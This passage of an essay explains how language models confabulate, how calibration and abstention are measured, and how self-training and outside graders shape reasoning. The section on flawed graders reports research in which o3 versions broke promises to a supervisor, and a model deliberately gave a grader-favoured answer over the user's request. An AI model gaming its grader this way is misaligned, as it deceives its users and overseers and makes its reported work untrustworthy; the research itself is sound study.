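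This part of the argument is less certain than the theorem, because developers don't train models only to do well on public tests. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. Those results show that later training can worsen calibration, but not that benchmark scoring was the cause.

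### One invention supports the next

In a chain of thought, a guess can become a premise. Suppose a user asks how old an obscure engraver was when a bridge opened. The model's weights contain the year the bridge opened, 1894, but not the year the engraver was born. The model gives his birth year as 1851, because sentences like this usually contain a year like that. It then subtracts correctly and gets 43. If the user asks whether the engraver was old enough to have worked on an atlas of 1870, the model reasons that he was 19 and probably an apprentice. Each later step is sensible, and the growing detail makes the answer more convincing, but all of it depends on a date the model made up. Hidden false premises in thought experiments have misled people in much the same way.

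Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, studied this kind of failure in models that take video as input. They used a physics simulator to make 1,404 pairs of tests, each pairing a question that a model could answer from the video with a nearly identical case in which it could not. In 202 pairs, a wall hid the outcome. In another 500, the video showed something very hard to predict, such as tumbling dice, and stopped before the end. The other 702 pairs kept the whole video but changed the question, for example by asking about a ball of a color that didn't appear.

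Pramono and colleagues scored each of 16 models as follows:

score = accuracy × (correct abstentions − false abstentions)

Accuracy is the share of answerable questions that the model got right. The terms in brackets are the shares of unanswerable and of answerable questions on which it abstained. A model that always or never abstains scores zero. When the instructions didn't mention abstaining, the best score was only 0.292, by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which abstained on 49% of the unanswerable questions. GPT-5, on a high reasoning setting, abstained on 10% of them.

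The researchers then classified about 100 confabulations from each of six models. Between 87% and 99% of them included invented visual observations. For instance, a model might describe a ball's path behind the wall and then correctly infer from that description where the ball would land. Checking only whether the conclusion followed from the description would miss most of these errors.

Thinking for longer had mixed effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained correctly 4 to 13 percentage points more often when it could think before answering. But on one set of questions with false premises, the thinking version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL abstained 71.7% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the version that answered directly. The thinking version expressed doubt in 24% of the chains of thought the researchers examined, more than any other thinking model they compared, but answered anyway. Pramono and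 colleagues suggest that the models may differ because of how developers trained them to reason, since rewarding fluent, committed reasoning without penalizing speculation would discourage restraint.

The models often had the information they needed to abstain. In a smaller Qwen model, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether a question was answerable. When they gave it one answerable and one unanswerable case of a kind it hadn't trained on, it could tell them apart up to 91% of the time. It did nearly as well on cases where the model had confabulated. (They chose the best layer of the model using the test results, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.)

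Telling models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient also made a large difference. With this instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a low reasoning setting, abstained on 86% of unanswerable questions, up from 30%, and its accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. Much of the problem was therefore a tendency to answer even when the evidence was insufficient. The tests used simulated scenes, and companies have since released better models, so the percentages may not apply to the newest ones.

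### Beliefs planted in a model

We usually can't tell exactly where a false premise entered a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) planted one deliberately. The prompt asked for a haiku about one topic, such as a cellphone. Ou left the text unchanged but altered the model's internal activity while it processed the prompt, to resemble that of a model about to write about something else, such as a quark.

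Ou tested six open models of modest size with eight pairs of topics. When asked to quote the request back, the models named the planted topic in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and topic pair. Of the 96 haikus Ou scored from four models, 95 were about the planted topic. Warnings hardly helped. Even when the prompt repeated the true topic, fewer than 5% of the haikus were about that topic alone, though some mentioned both. In one model, Ou used the same method to plant a prompt telling the model to check itself, and it never recovered the true topic in 24 attempts.

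Ou examined warned chains of thought from one model and found that in 29% of them, the model invented a story about the user to explain the conflict. In one case, it reasoned that the user had asked about a quark and then corrected the request to antibiotics, although the user had never mentioned antibiotics. In the other 71%, the model kept the planted topic without inventing a story.

This is an artificial failure, and nothing suggests that ordinary prompts cause it. When the wrong topic was requested in plain writing instead, the models corrected the mistake once warned. Other research that Ou discusses found that more capable models can sometimes detect a planted concept, but in that work the request remained intact. The experiment shows that a chain of thought can preserve a false premise instead of exposing it. If the model's representation of the question is wrong, rereading the question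 may not help, because the model makes the same mistake in interpreting it again.

### What models say about themselves

A model's description of how it tends to behave could help us judge when to trust it, if the description is accurate. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves*. They used nine evaluations to measure how often models behaved in certain ways, such as lying under pressure or misusing a tool, and then asked the models to predict their own rates. The study covered six small and medium-sized models, plus three leading models tested both with and without reasoning, for twelve versions in all.

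One evaluation measured, by academic subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected to it. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, predicted that it would never give in on any subject, but it did, and more often on some subjects than others.

Blandfort and Pawar measured accuracy by correlation, where 1 means that the predictions rose and fell perfectly with the measured rates and 0 means that the two were unrelated. When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04. This rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact questions. Their predictions of what "capable AI agents in general" would do on the same questions had a higher correlation with their own behavior, at 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves had the highest, at 0.35.

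The models seem to have been describing AI assistants in general, which they could have learned about from their training text. They couldn't easily have learned from it how they themselves would behave after training. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, however, they did give rates for themselves that were about 15 percentage points lower than their rates for AI agents in general.

The leading models weren't detectably better than the smaller ones at predicting their own behavior, though the uncertainty leaves room for a modest improvement. Fine-tuning models on records of their own behavior improved some predictions, but it also changed the behavior, so the records no longer fully matched the model. The study measured tendencies across many situations, so it doesn't rule out that a model can tell whether it knows a particular fact. But the results do mean that a model's claim that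 it always checks its work is very weak evidence that it does.

### Can a model find its own mistakes?

If one bad step leads to a confabulation, perhaps the model could go back and find that step. GPT-4 corrected itself about 420 and 700, but early systematic tests were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer for problems and then answer again. On 200 school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

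Huang and colleagues found that earlier studies reporting successful self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. On a multiple-choice test, anyone told after each attempt whether it was wrong can eventually find the answer by elimination. By the definition used here, this feedback is new data. Without it, the models often couldn't judge their own answers, and being asked to look for problems may have pushed them to change those answers.

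Developers have since trained newer models specifically to check their own work. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. One rewarded a model for solving problems, and the other rewarded it only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right.

Practice at solving problems raised the smallest model's accuracy in judging another model's solutions only from 45.6% to 46.0%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Practice at verification raised it to 62.3%. The difference was much smaller in the largest model tested, which reached 68.8% after solving practice and 69.5% after verification practice.

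More surprisingly, models trained only to verify became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. The two versions of the largest model averaged 38.4% and 38.9% on six tests, but the verification-trained version used only about a quarter as much text. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised the largest model's average to 40.3%.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether models could recover from early mistakes. They had GPT-4.1 insert errors into the first steps of solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked the models to continue. Models trained to verify reached the correct answer significantly more often than the original models, while models trained to solve problems improved only marginally. This task is much closer to what a model must do to recover from an invented premise.

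This training relied on correct answers from outside, so the models didn't learn to check themselves by reasoning alone. Once trained, they could check themselves on new problems without feedback. But the study covered only small models and mathematics, where a wrong step often contradicts something else on the page. A model that rereads its statement that the engraver was born in 1851 will find no contradiction, because an invented year looks just like a real one.

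### When repeated answers differ in meaning

Asking a model the same question several times can expose an error that rereading misses. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 answered 76.7% of school math problems correctly on one attempt, but 88.2% when they took the most common of nine answers. When several copies of the model debated one another, with the same number of responses, they got only 83.0% right. Voting helps when the wrong answers are scattered, so that the correct one is still the most common.

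The same idea can serve as a warning sign. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. A program asks a question several times, puts answers that mean the same thing into one group, and calculates the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose a model is asked three times for the capital of France and replies "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris". The wording differs but the meaning is the same, so p is 1 and the semantic entropy is zero. DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Kalai's birthday have three different meanings, so each p is 1/3 and the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. This is the highest value possible with three answers, and it correctly suggests that the model was guessing.

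In longer runs, the value usually falls in between. If five of ten answers are 15 June, three are 3 July and two are 1 January, the entropy is about 1.49 bits. A user would have good reason to look the date up, even though half of the answers agree. But a high value doesn't always indicate a problem. If someone asks for an example of a prime number, ten different answers could all be correct.

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. If all ten answers give the same wrong date, the entropy is zero, just as it is for Paris. This can happen when the training text contains a common misconception, which the model has learned as thoroughly as any fact. It can also happen when the way a model processes a question keeps producing the same mistake. DeepSeek-V3 never gave the correct number of Ds, but it always answered 2 or 3, so the entropy couldn't have been more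 than 1 bit.

Ou's planted topics are an extreme example. Repeated answers to the same prompt were almost perfectly correlated, so a test based on disagreement would have rated the false belief as very secure. Agreement shows that a process is consistent, but the process must also lead to the truth to produce knowledge. The same limitation applies to training a model on its own majority answers.

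### Confidence and abstention

We can also ask a model how sure it is, but we can check whether its confidence is well calibrated only by comparing many answers with the truth. Good calibration on one kind of question doesn't guarantee it on another. Claude's forecast about the Riemann hypothesis, for example, was very confident and badly wrong. Stated confidence shares the main weakness of semantic entropy, since whatever makes a model repeat an error can make it sound sure. In Ou's experiment, the models showed no sign of uncertainty unless there was a warning.

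Abstention tests measure whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) asks factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. It rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones, but not refusals. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. Because the rate leaves out correct answers, a model that knows nearly everything could have a very high rate and still make few errors.

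Two models from 2026 show the difference. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best overall score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but an overall score of 46. If the overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, we can work out roughly what happened on every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
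|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 70% |

The first row doesn't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding. Claude answered more questions correctly, but Gemini was right more often when it gave a definite answer. Leaving out partial answers, about 93% of Gemini's answers were right, compared with 76% of Claude's. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate in the test, at 4%.

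A newer model may guess more often than its predecessor. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher overall than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong answers. But Opus 5 also answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Greater knowledge can therefore raise a model's overall score even when the model guesses more.

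Some models often abstain. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, answered "Unsure" to 55.2% of the questions on a multilingual test of facts and got 12.1% wrong, so it answered at most a third correctly. In a separate test, it rejected false premises in questions 80% of the time.

The hallucination rates that companies report are hard to compare because they depend on the questions asked and how hallucination is defined, and companies can also revise them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI first announced a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra but had changed it to 2% by late afternoon the same day. It also lowered the figure for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made corrections so that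 the numbers would be its best estimates.

Even a figure that is accurate for one kind of ignorance may not hold for another. In tests by Pramono and colleagues, models detected impossible questions about four times as often as missing visual evidence. GPT-5 Pro abstained on 23.8% of questions with a false premise in the wording, but on only 0.4% of those where the wording was fine and the video stopped before the outcome.

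## What does a model learn when it trains on its own reasoning?

Self-training changes a model's weights, so what the model learns from its own reasoning can outlast the conversation. Training on good reasoning makes the model better at problems of that kind, but if the reasoning was a confabulation, the model may learn the confabulation.

The training is usually reinforcement learning. People supply the problems, or the model writes its own. The model attempts each problem several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ. A program scores the attempts and adjusts the model's weights, and the adjusted model attempts the next batch of problems. This often repeats for hundreds of rounds.

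The most common methods weight each attempt by how far its score is from the average for that problem. If three of five attempts score 1 and two score 0, the average is 0.6, so training makes the three more likely, with a weight of 0.4 each, and the two less likely, with a weight of 0.6 each. If all five have the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem.

The loop works the same way whether or not the scores are accurate, so what the model learns depends mainly on where the scores come from.

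### Training on the majority answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which uses the model's most common answer in place of the correct one. The model attempts a problem 64 times, and each attempt scores 1 if it agrees with the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers trained models on a test's questions, without the answers, and then gave them the same test. The score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on a 2024 contest for strong high school students.

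Voting helps when the right answer is already ahead. Suppose each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the attempts are independent, and all the wrong ones give the same answer. The chance that at least three of five attempts are right is:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

Choosing the majority answer amplifies whichever answer the model already tends to give, right or wrong. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of five independent attempts is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right 85% of the time. If each attempt has only a 40% chance, those figures fall to 32% and 15%.

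Wrong answers often differ from one another, so the right answer can win with less than half of the votes. *Label-free steering* (2026) gives a limit on how often the vote goes wrong when the right answer is the model's most likely one. With K possible answers, G attempts and a lead of Δ over the runner-up:

chance of a wrong vote ≤ (K − 1) × e^(−GΔ²/2)

If there are four possible answers and the right one leads by 20 percentage points, a majority vote over 400 attempts has at most about a 0.1% chance of picking a wrong answer. But if a wrong answer leads, extra attempts make it more certain to win. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the random error from the systematic error and notes that more training data need not reduce the systematic error.

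The vote also can't add any information about the world that the model's weights didn't already contain. On a four-option multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 29.1%, hardly better than guessing, and fell to 27.7% after training on its own votes. Qwen3-8B rose from 48.1% to 53.0%.

### Sharpening

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call the effect of such training sharpening, because the model concentrates its probability on answers it already preferred. They consider a common form of training with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the previous version of the model. If p is the leading answer's share of the attempts, the best possible result of one round is a new share of:

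p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the leading answer by the same factor each round. Suppose the factor is 2, a wrong answer leads with 40%, the right answer has 30%, and others share the rest. The odds of the leading answer go from 2:3 to 4:3, then 8:3, 16:3 and 32:3. After four rounds, the wrong answer has 91% and the right one 4%. Real training makes only part of this change in each round, but He and colleagues prove that it ends with all the probability on the answer that led at the start, provided that answer never loses the lead.

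Other methods reward a model for confidence instead of agreement. Some score an attempt by the probability the model gave to the words it wrote, and others by how low its uncertainty was about each next word. These methods also sharpen, but multiplying the probabilities of all the words favors short answers, because every extra word makes the product smaller. Rewarding low average uncertainty favors repetition, because the next word is easy to predict when a phrase keeps repeating.

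He et al. trained a small Qwen model with a confidence reward on 25 mathematics problems, one problem at a time. On 22 of them, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

### Early gains, then collapse

In longer runs, training a model on its own majority-vote answers often works well for a while and then fails badly. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with training on correct answers. The two methods worked about equally well on two sets of problems. On a third set of 17,398 harder problems, the vote-trained model improved just as fast at first but peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps. Its accuracy then fell sharply, even though its reward was higher than ever.

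After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question was. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this perfectly solves the task the model was really given, because when all its attempts give the same answer, they all agree with the majority.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a run in which a model learned to answer 1 to almost everything. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy dropped from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose correct answer is 1. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because all its other attempts also gave 0 as the final answer.

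He et al. found the same rise and fall with all five rewards they tested. Better settings only delayed the fall, and even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Models trained on only 32 or 128 problems didn't collapse within 600 steps, but those trained on 512 or more did. The researchers suggest that training on a few problems changes the model only locally, while training on thousands shifts its behavior everywhere.

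Most of the ways to prevent a collapse use outside information. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping at the peak, which requires some correct answers to detect. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that supplying correct answers to selected problems on which the vote was wrong greatly reduced the damage. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to attempts that pass a check with an external tool. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses no outside answers. It has the model also vote on a rephrased version of each question, and accuracy stayed stable where ordinary voting declined. Rephrasing exposes answers that depend on the wording, but not mistakes that the model makes however the question is worded.

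### How wrong votes can still help

Sharpening doesn't fully explain these results. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right on 66.4% of 500 competition problems before the model trained on its own votes, and on 85.2% afterward. A model that had only learned to repeat its original majority answers would have stayed at 66.4%.

Part of the explanation is that a wrong vote still gives most attempts the correct score. Suppose 10 of 64 attempts give the wrong answer 12, four give the right answer, and the other 50 each give a different wrong answer. The vote picks 12, so 14 attempts get the wrong score, but the other 50 correctly get zero. On the 2024 contest, Zuo and colleagues found that the vote was right only 37% of the time at the start of training, yet 92% of the scores were correct.

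Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, add that training on one problem affects the model's answers to others. In a typical batch, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem comes from training on that problem. Wrong votes therefore do little harm if they push the model in unrelated directions, because their effects mostly cancel out, while right votes push in a common direction.

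They tested this by reversing some of the correct scores. Reversing 20% at random left the direction of training unchanged. When they instead reversed 20% systematically, by penalizing the longest correct attempts and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones, the match with the right direction fell from about 1 to 0.29. When they reversed 31% this way, the match was slightly negative, so training would have made the model worse. A misconception that affects many problems in the same way should be harmful for the same reason.

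The skill that transfers from one problem to another may be fairly simple. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on the easiest of the 500 problems, its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, and its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model may often have rambled until it reached the limit. Learning to finish and to state the answer clearly would help on every problem, even those where the vote was wrong, without teaching the model new mathematics.

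### When judging is easier than solving

A model could score its attempts more accurately by judging each one than by counting how many reach the same answer. This depends on the generation-verification gap, which is how much better a model is at judging answers than producing them. The gap is large for factoring a number such as 8051, because finding the factors takes some work but checking them takes only one multiplication. It is close to zero for recalling an obscure person's birthday, because a model that doesn't know the date can't recognize it either.

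He and colleagues tried this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A small Qwen model attempted the puzzles and then judged its own solutions, and those judgments were its only reward. The version that had already learned to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. A more basic version's judgments became less accurate around training step 200, as the model began to exploit its own weaknesses as a judge, but later recovered.

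Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how closely a model trained using only problems and its own judgments could match one trained on correct answers. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, A says, "B and I are both knaves." A knight couldn't truthfully say this, so A is a knave. The statement is then false, so B is a knight. A proposed solution is easy to test against each statement, but the number of possible solutions doubles with each extra person.

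The main model was Google's Gemma 3 4B, which solved 31.0% of the puzzles before training. It judged each of its attempts several times, kept the clear verdicts, and trained on pairs of one approved and one rejected attempt. One round raised its accuracy to 40.7%. Accuracy rose to 42.2% when the model revised rejected attempts, to 44.1% when it repeated the process, and to 44.8% when it went from easy puzzles to hard ones. Training with correct answers raised accuracy to 53.3%.

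The model's size made a big difference. A version with a quarter as many weights hardly improved, from 7.8% to 8.4%, presumably because it couldn't judge its attempts well enough. A version three times as large reached 52.8% by revising its attempts, close to the 53.6% it reached with correct answers. So a model that judges well enough can do nearly as well without correct answers on puzzles like these, where the statements contain everything needed to check a solution. On more realistic reasoning problems, the gains were modest, and performance sometimes declined.

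Several models can also judge one another. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three small models from different companies answer a question in turn, each reading the earlier answers. The last answer serves as the reference. Every earlier answer then gets a score r, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the reference becomes, for the model that wrote the earlier answer, once that model takes its own answer into account. The weight of the answer in training is:

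1 / (1 + e^(r/3))

An answer gets a weight of 0.5 if it doesn't change the probability of the reference (r = 0), and 0.27 if it makes the reference about 20 times more probable (r = 3). The second weight is lower on the idea that a model already in line with the group needs less correction. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems, and the generation-verification gap shrank by 26% to 40%.

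I find the gains more convincing than the explanation for them. Each of the earlier models trains on its own answer, and answers that fit the reference poorly count for more, so it isn't obvious why this training would bring a model closer to the group. The method also depends on the models making different mistakes. If all three learned the same misconception from similar text, the reference will contain it too.

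### Scores from outside

A checker removes this weakness because its results don't depend on the model's beliefs. STaR, a method that Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, used problems with known answers. The model wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer. When the model failed, they gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this step the key insight. Providing the answer lets a model learn from problems it can't yet solve, but checking only the answer can also reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one.

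AlphaZero didn't need an answer key for chess, because the rules determine who has won. It played against itself, searched ahead before each move, and trained a network to predict both the moves the search selected and the winner of the game. The search selected better moves than the network did alone, so the network always had better moves to imitate.

Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, applied a similar idea to programming. A language model writes short programs and turns them into problems, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that would produce a given output. It earns one reward for setting problems that are neither trivial nor impossible for it, and another for solving them. An interpreter runs the code to check whether each problem is valid and each answer is correct. No person writes any of the problems or solutions.

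The interpreter's results are new data, like those of a proof checker. They can also include facts that don't follow from logic alone, since people designed the programming language and could have designed it differently. A model that has never learned how a language treats a negative index can't deduce it, but it can find out by running a program.

### Learning from an interpreter's answers

*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) reports a long series of such experiments, including the ones that failed. The model, Qwen3-4B, had to predict what short Lua programs would print, without writing any reasoning first.

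In the earliest version, the model trained in a closed loop on tasks it had set itself. It seemed to improve over three generations, but the same loop had produced the tests. When Schröder graded the models again with a neutrally worded request, most of the gain turned out to be adaptation to the test format.

He then built a separate exam from 889 programs whose output the original model had failed to predict in four attempts each. The model wrote its own practice programs, the interpreter ran them, and the model trained on the real output. In three independent runs, the models correctly answered 38, 31 and 34 exam items after one round and 67, 83 and 59 after three, up from 0. Versions that rewarded the model's own successful attempts, instead of showing it the interpreter's output, correctly answered only 21, 4 and 12 items after three rounds.

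This apparently steady improvement was fragile. When Schröder repeated the main recipe in four new runs, only one improved significantly at every step. The base of 0 also came partly from how he had chosen the exam. If a teacher makes a test entirely from questions a student has just missed, the student will probably do better next time without learning anything, because some of the misses were bad luck.

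The last series changed the procedure. In each round, the newest model proposed programs, and those it got wrong at least once in four attempts joined a growing pool. Schröder then retrained the original model from scratch on the whole pool. All four runs improved at every step on the old exam, reaching between 192 and 242 items. He also tested them on a fresh exam of 2,340 programs, which he had not chosen by the model's failures. For comparison, he trained other copies once, on programs that the original model had proposed:

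| Programs in training | Trained in rounds | Trained once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 300 | 8.7% | not tested |
| 900 | 13.8% | 12.4% |
| 2,100 | 16.7% | 14.6% |

The first round produced the largest gains on the old test but almost none on the new one. Later rounds helped, and accuracy roughly doubled overall. But training once on the same number of programs worked nearly as well, and the difference of 2.1 points could be due to chance. The model clearly learned from the interpreter, though it is uncertain whether choosing its own training material anew in each round also helped.

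The original model's majority answer over four attempts was right 8.1% of the time, no better than a single attempt, so voting would have added little. When the original model could reason before answering, it got at least 47.3% right. Training therefore let the model immediately give some answers that it could mostly have worked out already with more time. The full system showed no gain on larger software tasks or with a model of 27 billion weights.

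### New abilities or old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only brings out those it already has. Yang Yue and colleagues argued for the second view in 2025. They gave models k attempts at each problem, before and after training, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better when k was small, but the original models caught up when k was large. This suggests that the original models could already produce the right solutions, and that training just made those solutions more common.

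In some of Wilson and colleagues' results, a model trained on its own majority answers mostly learned to give on its first try the answer that a vote among its attempts would have given. The training improved the accuracy of single attempts by 23.7 percentage points, but the accuracy of a vote among 64 attempts by only 2.6 points. When the same model trained on correct answers instead, the accuracy of the vote improved by 9.9 points, so training with outside scores seems to do more than make the model give its majority answer more often.

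The argument depends on how many attempts we allow. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If one success in 256 counts as having the ability, the model already had it, although a user who asked once would nearly always get a wrong answer. A user who asked 256 times couldn't tell which answers were right without a checker.

The distinction may disappear for long problems. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and a model has a 10% chance of finding each one. Its chance of finding the whole proof is one in ten billion. If training on shorter problems raises the chance for each step to 90%, the model finds the whole proof about 35% of the time. It could already find each step occasionally, but it can now produce a proof that no realistic number of attempts would have produced before. I would call that a new ability, much as we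 say that someone has learned to play a sonata even if they could already play each note.

Real steps aren't independent, and this doesn't show that training usually has such an effect. Qi and colleagues found a limited effect on their puzzles. Three rounds of training on its own judgments raised the 4B model's score on puzzles with six to eight people from 10.3% to only 19.7%. One round on its own judgments followed by one with correct answers raised it to 30.2%.

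### Model collapse

The methods described so far all select or score what the model writes. If developers train on a model's output without selection, errors can build up over generations. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse. They trained successive generations of a small language model, each on text from the one before. Given a passage about medieval architecture, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colors.

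When each model trains on text generated by the previous one, rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of the original text, and each model trains on a sample of 1,000 words. The chance that the word is missing from the first sample is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A simple model gives no probability to a word missing from its sample, so the word won't appear in later samples either. Common words remain, and the text becomes increasingly uniform.

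Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that this happens because each generation's text replaces the previous one's. If developers keep the original data and add the new text to it, the error stays limited. We can see why with a "model" that stores only one number, the average height in a population. The first version estimates it from N people. It then generates N imaginary heights around its estimate, the next version estimates the average from those, and so on. If σ² is the variance of heights, the expected squared error after n generations is:

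Replacing the data: n × σ²/N

Keeping all the data: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²/N

When the old data is kept, each new batch of imaginary heights makes up a smaller share of the total (half the second time, a third the next time, and so on), so each new error matters less. After 100 generations, the squared error is 100 times as large if the data is replaced, but 1.63 times as large if it is kept. With the data kept, it never grows beyond about 1.64 times, however many generations follow.

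So keeping the original data prevents collapse, at least in cases like this, but it doesn't make the estimate better than the first one, because the imaginary heights contain no information about real people. Generated text can still help a language model by presenting what is already in the data in forms that are easier to learn from. In *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), Yang reports that a model trained on a fixed amount of human text improved its basic abilities with text it generated, without a stronger model as a teacher. This fits the experiments with the invented metal Zorvathine, in which varied restatements of a fact worked much better than repetition.

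### What a flawed grader teaches

Even a model trained on an outside score can learn the wrong thing, because it can earn a high score either by doing the task well or by learning what the grader looks for. As long as the grader rewards only good work, both strategies produce the same behavior, so we can't tell from the score which one the model has learned.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other set, these preferences were swapped. They then gave both copies a programming task that could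 be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

Late in the run, a copy that had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, while a copy that had learned that the grader rewarded honesty did so only 9% of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. During training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it believed would earn a reward. The invented documents may also have affected honesty by making promises more prominent, but they all did this, so it wouldn't explain such a large difference between the two copies.

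The same thing happened with harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Later versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. Deliberately rewarding another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, for cheating on tests increased the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Some models wrote openly about their graders. In one case, the user asked for an odd number, but a note in the data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number. In another, a model followed the user's preference, but only because it had concluded that graders would reward this.

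## Can an AI learn by acting in a world it imagines?

Language models reason mostly in words, but some AI systems learn in a way closer to picturing two balls on a string. They first learn from records of past experience to build a world model, a simulator that predicts the results of an action. An agent, a program that chooses actions, then practices inside the world model without further contact with the real environment. Lombrozo treats this as a machine counterpart of human mental simulation, and it also resembles Nersessian's account of thought experiments as mental models.

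### Imagined steps through a maze

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) traces the method back to Dyna, a family of programs that Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested one of them in a maze on a 6-by-9 grid. The program started with no information about the layout and received a reward only when it reached the goal. After each real step, it updated a model of where that action led and what reward followed. It then took imagined steps. In each one, it picked a square and an action, used the model to predict the next square and the reward, and learned from the prediction as it would from a real step.

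The program kept an estimate, e, of how good each square was. When a step led from square x to square y with reward r, it moved e(x) closer to:

r + γ × e(y)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1, so distant rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and we count only the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the square next to the goal is eventually worth 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. The program also became more likely to repeat an action that turned out better than it had estimated.

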